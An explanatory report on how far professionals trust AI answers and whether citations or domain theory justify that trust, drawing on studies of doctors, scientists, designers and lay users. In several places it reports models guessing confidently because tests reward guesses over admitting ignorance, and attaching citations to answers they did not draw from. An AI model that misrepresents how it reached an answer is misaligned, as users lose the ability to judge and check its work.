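# Trust in general-purpose AI answers in professional fields, and what citing domain knowledge changes

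## What it means to trust an answer, and how cited answers are produced

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a written request. Doctors, lawyers, engineers and designers now put questions from their work to general-purpose models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, which are built for any subject. Companies also sell specialised tools, such as OpenEvidence in medicine, which are built on a language model for one profession and usually answer from a selected body of sources. Researchers disagree about how far practitioners should trust the answers, and about whether a list of sources should change how much they trust them.

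*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of people working with ChatGPT that used the question "Is it illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado?" Suppose a landscape architect in Denver asks this because a client wants to water the garden of a twelve-flat building with rainwater from the roof. Without web search, the model replies that collection is legal for outdoor use only, with a limit of two barrels and 110 gallons in total. When she asks again with web search on, she gets the same sentences with three links, one of them to the state statute.

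With the uncited answer, the architect has only her own knowledge and the sound of the prose to judge whether the model has the rule right. The cited answer also lets her check whether the link opens, whether the statute states those limits, and whether it covers this building. If the statute allows barrels only at buildings with up to four dwellings, both answers are wrong for this client, but the cited one links to the text that shows the error. She still has to open the link, and its presence may make her surer of the answer before she does.

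### Trust, reliance and calibration

The usual terms for discussing trust in an answer come from research on autopilots and factory controllers. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. They treat reliance as behaviour. In their model, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape actions, but factors other than trust also affect the process. An operator may trust a controller and still have no time to engage it. Most researchers at the time used the definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. The two definitions can be combined for a written answer. Trust is a person's willingness to accept the answer as correct when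 they stand to lose if it is wrong, and reliance is what the person then does with it.

How much people trust an answer and how they use it can differ in practice. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers edited text that a model had written about scientific papers. In one condition, they saw ordinary source citations. In the other, the interface split the answer and the papers into separate claims and flagged the claims that lacked support. The more detailed display significantly lowered the researchers' trust, but they kept the model's wording to about the same extent. Time pressure and a cluttered screen may partly explain why. Still, a survey that asks practitioners whether they trust cited answers is not a substitute for a record of how they use them.

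Trustworthiness is a property of the tool. Lee and See equate it with the automation's actual capability. In *Mapping the Trust Terrain*, Khati, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 88 papers on trust, many from outside software engineering. They complain that authors often use "trust", "distrust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably, which makes it hard to tell whether a finding concerns the person or the machine.

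Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts answers and how often those answers are right. Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. Lee and See give examples of both from older machines. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in capability. A lawyer who gives 90 per cent confidence to every answer from a model that is right 90 per cent of the time has good calibration overall but poor resolution, because the lawyer trusts the wrong answers as much as the right ones.

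Lee and See name three kinds of information on which people base their trust in a machine: its past performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which it was designed. Citations look like information about process because they seem to show where an answer came from, but they do not always show this.

Nobody can check everything. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) describes a person B who has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe some proposition. B's reasons support the belief that A has done the inquiry, but they are not evidence for the proposition itself, and a chain of such reliance has to end with someone who holds the evidence. Hardwig thinks such belief is rational, and often more rational than working the matter out alone. Specialists rely on one another in this way too. His example is a particle physics article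 with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was arrived at, and he observes that "most footnotes that cite references are appeals to authority."

The formula doesn't fit language models well. When a model answers from training, no identifiable A has investigated the point. A citation supplies a possible A, such as a research group or a legislature, which restores a chain that a reader could in principle follow.

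Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that dependence on experts need not be as blind as Hardwig suggested. A novice can weigh the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track records. Two of Goldman's cautions apply well to AI answers. Quick, smooth delivery is a poor sign of expertise, because coached witnesses can learn it, and a language model writes fluently whether it is right or wrong. Agreement also adds little when everyone is repeating the same rumour, so three linked sources that copy one another provide about as much evidence as one. Unlike Goldman's novice, a practitioner has usable opinions in the field. The architect, for example, may remember that Colorado has strict rules about water.

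### Answering from training alone

A model without search cannot look up sources. In pretraining, the first stage of building the model, an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to fit a vast body of text. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the target as "a plausible continuation of the text, not a true one." When the model lacks the answer, the most probable continuation is still a confident-looking sentence.

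Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that this process yields errors even if the training text contains none. Their argument turns the model into a judge. Count a statement as valid if the model assigns it more than a threshold probability, and as an error otherwise. The rate at which the model generates errors is then at least

2 × (the judge's misclassification rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of erroneous ones) − δ,

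where δ measures a kind of miscalibration that is small after pretraining. Birthdays show why the bound bites. For each person there are 364 wrong dates to one right one, so the middle term nearly vanishes, and no pattern in other people's birthdays helps the judge. Facts that occur only once in the training text therefore set a floor. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

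Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the common tests discourage this because they award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, which is more than the zero for admitting ignorance.

The problem is worse in some subjects than in others. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites the established finding that models fabricate most about concepts that are rare in their training data, and notes that health and law are full of rare, specialised terms. But a model may still have stored a rare fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95–98 per cent of them when the prompt restored the original passage. Without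 intermediate reasoning, the same models failed to answer consistently on 25–33 per cent of the facts when the questions varied in wording and direction. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65 per cent of the facts that the models held but could not produce directly. This is encouraging for anyone who expects stronger models to need fewer sources, although a Wikipedia fact is an easier test than a dosage adjustment or a local building rule.

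A model can write references from memory, as it can any other text. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) asked six current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to name the web pages that users would want for 5,000 search queries, without searching. Only 38–61 per cent of the addresses they gave appeared in a pool of 349 million that people had clicked. Some of the others may well exist, so these figures don't show how many addresses were invented. But a link in an answer doesn't prove that the model looked anything up.

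### Answering from retrieved documents

Grounding makes an answer depend on identified domain knowledge instead of only on what the model learned in training. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and the model then uses them to write the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes seven stages for a practical system, which this report condenses into the five steps below. Most of the failures described below are taken from *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), for which Leung, Belbahri and colleagues built such a system and sorted its mistakes into 16 types.

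1. Preparing the documents. Software converts them to clean text and cuts them into passages, or chunks. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A cut in the wrong place does lasting damage. In one case a chunk that explained the Philippines' typhoons referred only to "the country", and the search passed over it. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that filtering can delete the text that holds the answer before any search begins. For the architect, the four-dwelling limit might land in a different chunk from the two barrels.

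2. Turning the question into a search. The system may reword the question, split it into parts or add related terms. If the architect never mentions the twelve flats, or the rewording drops them, the search has no reason to look for a limit on dwellings.

3. Finding and choosing passages. The system compares the question's list of numbers with those of the chunks, often alongside ordinary keyword matching. A second model, the reranker, may reorder the results, and only the top few go forward. Leung and colleagues asked which of two defendants had the longer sentence. Their system found the passage giving H. Price eight years, ranked it below the cutoff, and named G. Torres, who got four.

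4. Writing. The model receives the question, some instructions and the chosen passages. It can still fill gaps from training or from nowhere. When the question was about a hospital patient's past medical history, the system reported Parkinson's disease in a man who had been generally healthy before his symptoms began. In another case the passages did not mention whether a company had raised money in December 2018, and the answer was that it had raised none.

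5. Attaching citations. The instructions typically tell the model to cite a passage for each claim. The citation can then fail in two separate ways: the passage may not support the claim, or the model may not have used the passage at all.

Citation support means that the cited source backs up the claim it is cited for. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separated this from faithfulness, which requires that the model drew on the source to produce the answer. A model can produce an answer first and then cite whichever passage resembles it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, demonstrate this with a small model that correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. They pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode and ran the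 question again. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the episode summary, even though the Ledger article was still available. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered document in this way for between 9 and 15 per cent of claims, compared with 3 per cent on a set drawn from the wider web. Wallat and colleagues had reported that up to 57 per cent of citations were unfaithful. All these figures come from experiments that altered the documents, so they show how weak the link between an answer and its citation can be, but they don't measure how often citations are unfaithful in ordinary use. Khan and Bhuyan's model is also far weaker than the ones practitioners use now.

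How much this matters depends on how the reader uses the link. If the architect opens the statute and finds that it supports the claim, she can rely on the statute, and it makes little difference when the model attached the link. But if she doesn't open it and takes the link as a sign of how the model reached its answer, she may be wrong about the process even when the citation is correct.

### General-purpose models also search

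General-purpose models can use the same methods as specialised tools. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a documentation page for developers, describes how Claude, a general-purpose model, decides when to search and automatically cites its sources. Developers can also supply their own documents, which Claude cites in the same way as web results, according to Anthropic's *Search results*. OpenAI sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare organisations that draws on peer-reviewed studies and clinical guidelines and lists the title, journal, authors and date of each. The difference between general-purpose models and specialised tools is therefore one of degree, and lies in who selects the documents and how strictly the answer must keep to them.

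When the model decides whether to search, an answer can also fail because the model may skip the search. *FrontierFinance* (2026) tracked which web pages models tried to read while researching financial questions. For Claude Fable 5, 26.7 per cent of the attempts went to sites that had not come up in its searches, while for most other systems the figure was below 5 per cent. These sites were sensible choices, such as the US securities regulator's, but addresses supplied from memory failed to open significantly more often than those that came from a search.

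### Reasoning from a theory

An answer can also rest on domain knowledge without citing a document. Theory-based grounding bases the answer on a named theory, framework or set of principles from the field. For example, Colorado allots water by prior appropriation, the doctrine that whoever first put water to use has the first claim on it. An answer that uses this doctrine can explain why the state would limit rain barrels. Water caught on a roof may never reach a stream on which someone downstream holds an older right. Common-sense reasoning, which relies on general plausibility without the field's own evidence, rules or theory, would suggest that owners may keep the rain that falls on their roofs.

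To check a cited document, the reader asks whether it exists and contains what the answer attributes to it, whereas checking a cited theory means asking whether it applies to the case and whether the conclusion follows from it. Prior appropriation explains the restriction, but the figure of 110 gallons can't be derived from it. The statute gives that figure but may not explain it. Theories and documents can also be used together. PaperTrail bases its idea of what counts as a claim partly on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which evidence supports a claim through a stated or unstated warrant, and applies that idea to ordinary cited papers.

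### What a rise in trust is worth

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and a practitioner sees all 100, first without citations and then with them.

| | Without citations | With citations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 90 | 63 (70%) | 81 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 10 | 5 (50%) | 8 (80%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 20 points | 10 points |

Trust has risen because the reader accepts 89 answers instead of 68. Underreliance has fallen from 27 rejected right answers to 9, while overreliance has grown from 5 accepted wrong answers to 8. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers has halved, so the reader has become worse at telling them apart.

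Whether this is an improvement depends on the stakes. The citations bring 18 more right answers and 3 more wrong ones. If accepting a right answer brings a benefit *g* and accepting a wrong one causes a harm *c*, the change is worthwhile only when 18*g* is greater than 3*c*, that is, when the harm from a wrong answer is less than six times the benefit of a right one. That may be true for a list of possible plants for a dry garden, but it is hard to believe for a drug dose.

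In this example, the citations made the reader more willing to accept answers but hardly any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without citations, the reader rejected 32 answers, 27 of which were right. With citations, the reader accepted 21 of those 32, including 18 right ones. Picking 21 at random would have added between 17 and 18 right answers on average.

Real citations can help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In a controlled experiment by Kim and colleagues with 308 US adults, adding sources to answers that had no explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2 to 73.4 per cent and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2 to 68.2 per cent. Without sources, participants agreed more often with the wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The participants were not professionals answering questions from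 their own field, and the links led to real and mostly accurate pages, which not every system provides.

There are three competing views of what happens when practitioners are given cited answers at work. The first is that domain sources give practitioners good reason to trust an answer, the second is that citations raise trust whether or not they deserve it, and the third is that the strength of the model matters more than its sources. The disagreement is about whether the sources support the answers, whether practitioners check them, and whether expertise protects people from persuasive but wrong answers.

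## Why plausible reasoning does not satisfy practitioners, and the case for domain sources

The argument that domain sources earn trust starts with the case against relying on answers that cite none, which has three premises. First, practitioners have to justify their decisions by their own field's authorities. Second, a plausible answer can leave out an exception or a local condition without looking incomplete. Third, fluent writing is no longer evidence that the writer knows the subject.

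### What common sense misses

Common-sense reasoning relies on what is usually true, but much of a profession's knowledge concerns cases where the usual answer is wrong. In those cases, an answer based on common sense will still sound sensible. Colorado's restriction on rain barrels is an example. Nobody could deduce its limit of four dwellings, since the legislature could just as well have chosen six.

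Practitioners also ask a model an unrepresentative set of questions, because they settle routine matters from memory and ask when a case looks odd. Suppose common sense gives the right answer in 95 per cent of ordinary cases and 40 per cent of exceptional ones, and one case in ten is exceptional. Common sense is then right in about 90 per cent of all cases (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5). But if practitioners handle most ordinary cases themselves, so that half of their questions concern exceptional ones, it is right on only 67.5 per cent of the questions they ask.

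Those figures are invented, but there is some evidence of the skew. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 doctors training as general practitioners in Baden-Württemberg, Germany. Fifteen of them used AI at least several times a week, and the use they reported most often was generating possible diagnoses in ambiguous cases.

The argument has a gap, though, because a model that answers from training isn't limited to common sense. Calderon and colleagues found that current models had stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts they tested, and a model may have stored the four-dwelling limit too. Common sense may mislead the architect, but her caution is justified because a recalled rule and a likely-sounding substitute look the same on the screen, and she can't tell which one she is reading.

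### Having to justify the decision

The German trainees broadly agreed that "The LLM said so" does not justify a clinical decision, and 11 of the 17 said that responsibility stays with the doctor. One described reading an answer and concluding, "I still have to validate it with a source I know and trust." Twelve said they compared answers with guidelines or standard reference works. Only six mentioned opening the sources the AI supplied.

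These doctors want an authoritative source before they act, but they often find it themselves. Fourteen of them treated AI as a source of ideas, and an uncited list of possible diagnoses can serve that purpose. The doctors need justification later, when they make a decision, and a citation in the answer saves them a search.

Because the interviews were open, the counts include only trainees who brought a subject up, so more than six may open the links. Dreher and colleagues contacted 48 trainees and interviewed 17, all of them users. They acknowledge that participants may have given answers that put them in a good light, and a doctor talking to another doctor has good reason to describe careful checking.

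Specialists in sustainability objected more strongly to missing sources. Qayyum, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *SpheriCity*, built a chatbot that retrieves passages from 36 reports on how cities manage materials and waste, about 2,800 pages in all. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the answers. Six specialists rated the answers to 13 questions in sessions of two hours or more. They found answers that named the report, city and page more credible, and were sceptical of answers without traceable evidence, however fluent. Qayyum and colleagues conclude that the specialists treated a missing citation as disqualifying. They attribute this to a professional norm, since people in this field learn to trace claims to primary evidence and have to defend their recommendations to others.

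"Disqualifying" is the researchers' interpretation of written comments. The specialists saw three versions of each answer, which differed in how the software chose its passages. The researchers did not plan a version without citations, so the ratings don't measure how much trust falls when sources are missing. The specialists also came from the researchers' professional network and judged prepared answers that no decision depended on.

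People who search for research data have similar habits. In *From keywords to semantics*, Halstead, Green and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 27 doctoral students, academics, data-service staff and analysts from local government and charities. They asked participants to imagine using a language model to find data on fuel poverty. Participants said they weigh what kind of document a dataset comes from and how often others have cited it. When unsure, they ask colleagues, because a human contact can point them to sources they trust. They also wanted a page of search results so they could choose the dataset themselves. Most of the discussion treated the tool as hypothetical, so these findings describe how participants expected to behave.

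The case for domain sources fits software engineers poorly. Khati and colleagues supplemented their literature review with a survey that produced 25 usable responses, 40 per cent of them from students. When asked what trust in a language model means, respondents most often described code that meets the requirements and passes its tests. They also chose accuracy most often, for every task, from a list of nine factors that might affect their trust. For writing code, 94 per cent chose it, and all respondents did so for writing tests and repairing programs. The reputation of the source mattered less, although people with more experience of language models gave it more weight than newcomers did.

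Practitioners want whatever their field accepts as proof, which in software is often a test and in law or medicine is usually a document. When an engineer can test a program within seconds, nobody needs an authority to vouch for the code. But a town planner may wait ten years to learn whether a recommendation was sound, and a doctor whose patient recovers may never learn whether the drug helped.

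Even in software, code can pass every test written for it and still be insecure, and some respondents included security in their definition of trust. Three-quarters trusted models to write tests, compared with 52.9 per cent (nine out of 17) for writing code. This suggests that trust depends on the task, but the groups are too small to show by how much.

### Errors that leave no visible gap

The best evidence that plausible prose hides omissions comes from scientists who read answers about their own papers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), two scientists wrote 68 questions about their publications and commented on a retrieval-augmented system's answers. The team sorted the faults into 20 types. Ten other scientists, recruited at NASA's Langley Research Center, then each wrote 12 questions about three of their own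 papers. They thought aloud as they read the answers, first without guidance and then with a checklist of error types.

One of the ten had asked about the benefits of a safety system during "nominal operation", meaning normal running. The system engages only in a crash, but the model answered as though a crash could count as nominal operation. The scientist remarked that "you'd have to have that background knowledge" to see that the two states exclude each other. Such an answer may describe the safety system accurately but be wrong about when the description applies, and a reader from outside the field has no reason to question that.

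Other errors were just as hard to see from outside:

- A scientist asked how diffractive optics are made and received an account of their properties and uses. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said. "But it's not the question that was asked."
- When the question was what a diffractive optic is, the model listed reflection, refraction and absorption alongside diffraction. These are all real optical processes, but such a device works by diffraction.
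- An answer about how engineers had tested a set of microphones named the four correct measurements and left out the frequency and sound pressure used for calibration, without which the results can mislead.
- The model expanded "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem" when it stands for blade vortex interaction, and went on to build a coherent explanation on the wrong term.

Before they saw the checklist, all ten scientists had found at least one answer that misinterpreted a paper. Eight had found an answer that missed the main point, and eight had found one that lacked important details. They could spot these problems because they had written the papers. One worried that readers who had not studied a paper closely would never know that the model had ignored a whole section of it.

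These results support the premise about omissions, but they also count against a simple case for domain sources. The system had access to the scientists' papers and was instructed to answer only from them and to cite them. In the safety-system example, the author probably never thought to write down the missing knowledge because every colleague already knew it. Retrieval can supply what a field has written down, but some of the omissions that make practitioners wince are of knowledge the field takes for granted.

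The error rates are probably out of date. The researchers used Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model that an institution can run on its own computers, because some laboratories can't send documents to outside services. Current models are much stronger and presumably make fewer of these mistakes. The types of error are likely to outlast these rates, since a correct answer to a neighbouring question will look convincing whichever model writes it.

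The sessions also showed that people who sincerely value sources may still not check them. All ten scientists compared the answers with their papers, and several praised the system for reporting that it couldn't read a figure, but only one set out to check whether the citations were correct. The checklist later led several others to invented citation details that they had missed.

Local conditions caused similar trouble in SpheriCity. Some answers treated Florida as a city. Others included Panama City when the question was about Southeast Asia, or used a report on Athens, Georgia, when the question was about a group of cities that doesn't include Athens. According to Qayyum and colleagues, the specialists would reject an entire answer over a single mistake of this kind. In an earlier workshop, three specialists had explained that advice generalised across cities can mislead even when each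 statement in it is accurate. They preferred a partial answer they could verify to a complete one they couldn't.

Here too the system drew on domain documents and still made the errors. But in the Athens case, a specialist who knows which cities are in the group can see immediately from the cited Athens report that the evidence comes from the wrong place. Without the citation, the claim might have passed as a finding about the group.

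### When good writing stops being a signal

The premise about fluency can be stated as a calculation. Before reading an answer, a reader gives some odds that it will be right. On seeing that it is well written, the reader should multiply those odds by

P(well written | right) ÷ P(well written | wrong).

Suppose engineers who understand a problem write a clear report 90 per cent of the time, and those who don't understand it do so 30 per cent of the time. The ratio is 3, so a clear report turns even odds that the engineer understands the problem into odds of 3 to 1. A language model writes clearly in nearly every case, whether it is right or wrong. Its ratio is close to 1, so the clarity of its answer should barely change the reader's odds that the answer is right.

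This is a good reason to ignore how an answer is written, but a weaker reason to distrust the answer. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time on a certain kind of question, it is still right that often when the reader ignores its style. Whether to trust it depends on its record, and practitioners rarely have a record for the unusual cases where they most want help.

Plausible answers influence practitioners even when they know the risk. Seven of the German trainees said that such answers can lead doctors to adopt suggestions uncritically, and three admitted that AI had strongly influenced them. One said that an elaborate answer encourages reliance and less critical questioning. Nine described a false sense of security, including one who felt reassured, "but with such an aftertaste", when the AI came up with the same idea as they had.

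The SpheriCity specialists said that they distrusted answers that sounded complete but contained unsupported details. On a five-point scale, they rated answers based on passages with similar meaning higher than answers based on a network of linked terms, by 0.42 points for depth and 0.33 points for perceived accuracy. Yet their comments mentioned subtle errors in some of the passage-based answers. These fuller answers may have been more accurate, or they may only have seemed so because they were fuller. The researchers did not measure error rates, so the study can't show which.

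A specialist who ignores how well an answer is written can still check the parts they know about. If errors tend to occur together, it is reasonable to reject a whole answer for calling Florida a city, because a system that mistakes a state for a city has probably got other details of place wrong. But finding no errors in the familiar part is only weak evidence that the unfamiliar part is correct, and the unfamiliar part is usually why the specialist asked. One German trainee similarly said that it takes a certain amount of knowledge to notice that an answer is wrong.

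### Answers from a field's own literature

Practitioners may have good reasons to want sources even if the sources don't improve the answers. A blinded comparison in orthodontics addresses whether they do. In *Domain-Specific vs. General-Purpose Large Language Models in Orthodontics*, Aksakallı, Giray and Temel (2026) tested their own specialised tool, AlimGPT, against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3. AlimGPT runs on GPT-4 Turbo and retrieves passages from 25 orthodontic textbooks and five years of journal articles. Four orthodontists rated each system's answers to 14 questions on topics such as closing an open bite with aligners.

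The researchers put every answer into the same format and removed model names, logos and links, so AlimGPT's advantage, where it had one, can't have come from the look of a linked reference. The orthodontists rated it more useful than all three general-purpose models and more reliable than Gemini and Llama, but not significantly more reliable than GPT-4o. All the systems handled definitions and basic explanations well. The researchers thought AlimGPT stood out on detailed treatment decisions, as one would expect from an argument about exceptional cases.

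This is modest support for domain sources. There were only four raters, the researchers who built the tool also wrote the questions, and all the models are now old. AlimGPT's makers also describe training it on orthodontic text, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from retrieval. Ratings of the credibility of an answer's sources did not differ significantly between any two systems, and the orthodontists agreed with one another less on that scale than on any other.

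The German trainees were divided about specialised tools. Three had more trust in the AI built into Amboss, a medical reference platform, because it draws on a defined set of sources. Another three found ChatGPT faster or more helpful. These preferences are compatible, since a doctor can find ChatGPT better at thinking through a case and still turn to Amboss for something to rely on.

### Answers built on a theory

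Many professional questions have no document that settles them. No statute or guideline determines whether a particular chart suits its audience, for example, so designers rely on principles. Grounding AI answers in design theory could give designers reasons from their own field that they can inspect and dispute, as a citation does for a lawyer.

Ahn, Bach and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this with people who make data visualisations in *From Answer Givers to Design Mentors*. Their system, DesignMentor, uses the cognitive apprenticeship model, a theory of teaching that adapts craft apprenticeship to mental work. An apprentice can watch a master carpenter's technique but cannot see an expert's reasoning, so the teacher has to make that reasoning visible. The model has six methods. In modelling, the expert performs the task while the learner watches. In coaching, the expert comments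 on the learner's current work. In scaffolding, the expert gives hints and partial help, then withdraws them as the learner improves. In the other three, the learner does more of the work by explaining their own reasoning (articulation), comparing it with an expert's (reflection) and setting their own problems (exploration).

The researchers began with transcripts in which 12 practitioners had discussed a chart once with a human expert and once with ChatGPT. ChatGPT offered finished suggestions 73 times and never used scaffolding. The human experts used scaffolding 32 times and offered finished suggestions 23 times. From this material the researchers wrote instructions for a customised version of ChatGPT, which takes the user through three stages:

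1. It describes what it sees in the uploaded chart, then asks about the user's goal, audience and concerns.
2. It criticises the existing design and offers hints and principles. It proposes a finished solution only if the user needs one.
3. It asks the user to compare the new design with the old one and plan what to do next.

The researchers illustrate this with an invented example in which an analyst uses fifteen colours for the fuels on a map of power plants. DesignMentor notes that the colours don't separate renewable from non-renewable energy and suggests using colour to group related fuels. When the analyst objects that broad groups would hide important fuels, DesignMentor proposes greens and blues for renewables, purple for nuclear power, and browns and greys for fossil fuels.

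In the experiment, eight students, seven researchers and nine practitioners each brought a chart of their own and discussed it for ten minutes with DesignMentor and ten minutes with ordinary ChatGPT-4o. They knew the systems only as Version A and Version B, and the researchers varied the order. The table gives some of the average ratings on a five-point scale.

| What participants rated | DesignMentor | ChatGPT-4o | Significant difference? |
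|---|---|---|---|
| Helped clarify goals | 4.28 | 3.32 | Yes |
| Criticised the current design | 4.24 | 3.64 | Yes |
| Made them aware of their own design decisions | 4.16 | 2.92 | Yes |
| Gave clear and specific feedback | 4.44 | 3.84 | Yes |
| Identified next steps | 3.84 | 3.80 | No |
| Required mental effort | 2.92 | 2.40 | No |

Conversations also averaged 6.2 turns with DesignMentor and 3.1 with ChatGPT. More of DesignMentor's suggestions were about the chart's purpose and the choice of data, while ChatGPT's focused on visual details such as colour scales and legends. One participant had plotted survey responses as violin plots, which show the shape of a distribution. ChatGPT advised keeping them, and DesignMentor advised stacked bars, which make groups easier to compare. He chose the bars and said the step-by-step discussion had made the decision easy.

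Participants' preferences varied with the stage of their design. All those still exploring ideas preferred DesignMentor, as did 91 per cent of those developing a design, but 64 per cent of those evaluating a nearly finished chart preferred ChatGPT. People with advanced or expert skills also leaned towards ChatGPT, although the differences by expertise were not statistically significant. One participant called explaining everything to the chatbot a waste of time and said, "I just wanted answers." These results suggest that theory may not win over experienced practitioners, because they may already have done the reasoning it requires.

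Ahn and colleagues did not ask participants whether they trusted the advice, and no independent judge assessed whether the charts improved. The ratings are firmer evidence than the counts, some of which look unreliable. The counts for supportive behaviours such as encouragement are identical to those for human experts in the earlier transcripts, and the text contradicts the results table on whether the user or the AI wrote more.

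A further difficulty is that the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the theory from the effect of the questions DesignMentor asks. Cognitive apprenticeship is a theory of teaching. It guides how DesignMentor conducts a conversation, but it doesn't cover design questions such as whether stacked bars suit survey data. DesignMentor asks people about their audience and goals before it advises them, and any system with that information could give more relevant advice. To tell the two effects apart, the researchers would have needed a third version that asked the same questions without the theory. The experiment also covers only one branch of design and doesn't test theory-based answers in counselling, teaching or planning.

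An answer can also name a theory without using it. After users in a pilot asked to see how the process worked, the researchers had DesignMentor label its methods in the conversation with tags such as "Scoping". Such a tag shows which method the model was instructed to use, but not that the method shaped the advice. A model could likewise open its reply to the architect with the doctrine of prior appropriation and then state a limit it had guessed. Khan and Bhuyan showed that a model can attach a document to an answer it would have given anyway, and it could do the same with a theory.

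A practitioner can test for this by asking what the theory rules out. In Ahn and colleagues' energy example, DesignMentor's explanation includes the principle that categories must be aligned to be compared across regions. That principle counts against a separate pie chart for each continent and in favour of bars on a common baseline. If a rival principle would lead to the same advice, the cited principle contributed nothing to it. Researchers could run a similar test by showing practitioners identical advice with and without the theory's name, much as others have tested links by attaching random or invalid citations to answers. Ahn and colleagues did not include such a comparison, so some of DesignMentor's higher ratings may have come from the theory names alone.

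## The case that citations raise trust whether or not they deserve it

The second view is that practitioners do want sources, as those in the last section did, but that readers trust an answer more as soon as they see a citation, before anyone opens it. The Denver architect may be reassured simply by seeing a link below the two-barrel limit, even though a link to the wrong statute would look much the same.

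If software attaches links to every answer, a link is no better a sign that the answer is right than good writing is. Only the content of the linked page can justify more trust. Supporters of the second view therefore need to show that links raise trust among people who haven't read the pages, and that bad links raise it about as much as good ones.

### Two theories of why links raise trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, base their predictions partly on the work of the philosopher Annette Baier, which they take to mean that trusting someone involves not monitoring them. With an AI answer, monitoring means checking the source. Ding and colleagues expected people to trust an answer more if they could check it, even if they never did, and expected those who did check to have doubts about it.

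The other idea is social proof, taken from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. People are more likely to do something when they see others doing it, such as choosing a restaurant with a queue outside, and a citation seems to show that somebody else endorses the claim. But social proof fits citations only loosely, because the author of a cited page has usually never seen the model's answer. Hardwig's description of footnotes as appeals to authority seems closer to what happens.

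If links raise trust because readers treat them as endorsements, five links should raise it more than one, but if readers only need to know that they could check, one link should work nearly as well as five.

Some people take a link as a sign of how the model reached its answer, which it may not be. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight young Americans who use chatbots. One said of a linked answer that "it makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". In a small study that Kim and colleagues ran before their experiment, a participant who knew language models well said, "I would think of the citation itself as an explanation".

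A link can raise trust only if the reader notices it. *How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference*, an eye-tracking study of chatbot layouts, cites prominence–interpretation theory, according to which a feature of a page affects its credibility only if the reader sees it and then interprets it.

### Random links

Ding and colleagues tested their predictions in March 2024 on 303 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant typed in ten questions of their own, and ChatGPT answered in at most three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one, or five. Their software found links by searching Google for pages that matched the finished answer, so ChatGPT had not used them to write it. For some participants, the software replaced these links with ones from other people's questions.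 Citations appeared as numbers, and participants saw a web address only when they moved the mouse over its number. They then rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not significant, which fits the checking explanation better than social proof. When adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, the results showed that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with none, and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones.

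Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but their figures support this only weakly. The gain for random citations over none is about 0.13 (0.39 minus 0.27), and each figure has a standard error of about 0.09, so the gain could easily be due to chance. In the only direct comparison they report, uncited answers averaged 7.73 and answers whose random citations participants had checked averaged 7.55, a difference that was also not significant.

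The gap in trust between random and relevant citations is odd, because participants checked only about one cited answer in ten and could not see that a link was random without checking. Trust in the checked answers would have had to fall by nearly three points for those checks alone to lower the average by 0.27, but checked answers with random links averaged less than one point below cited answers as a whole. Ding and colleagues also looked for a drop in trust in later answers after participants found a random link, and did not find one.

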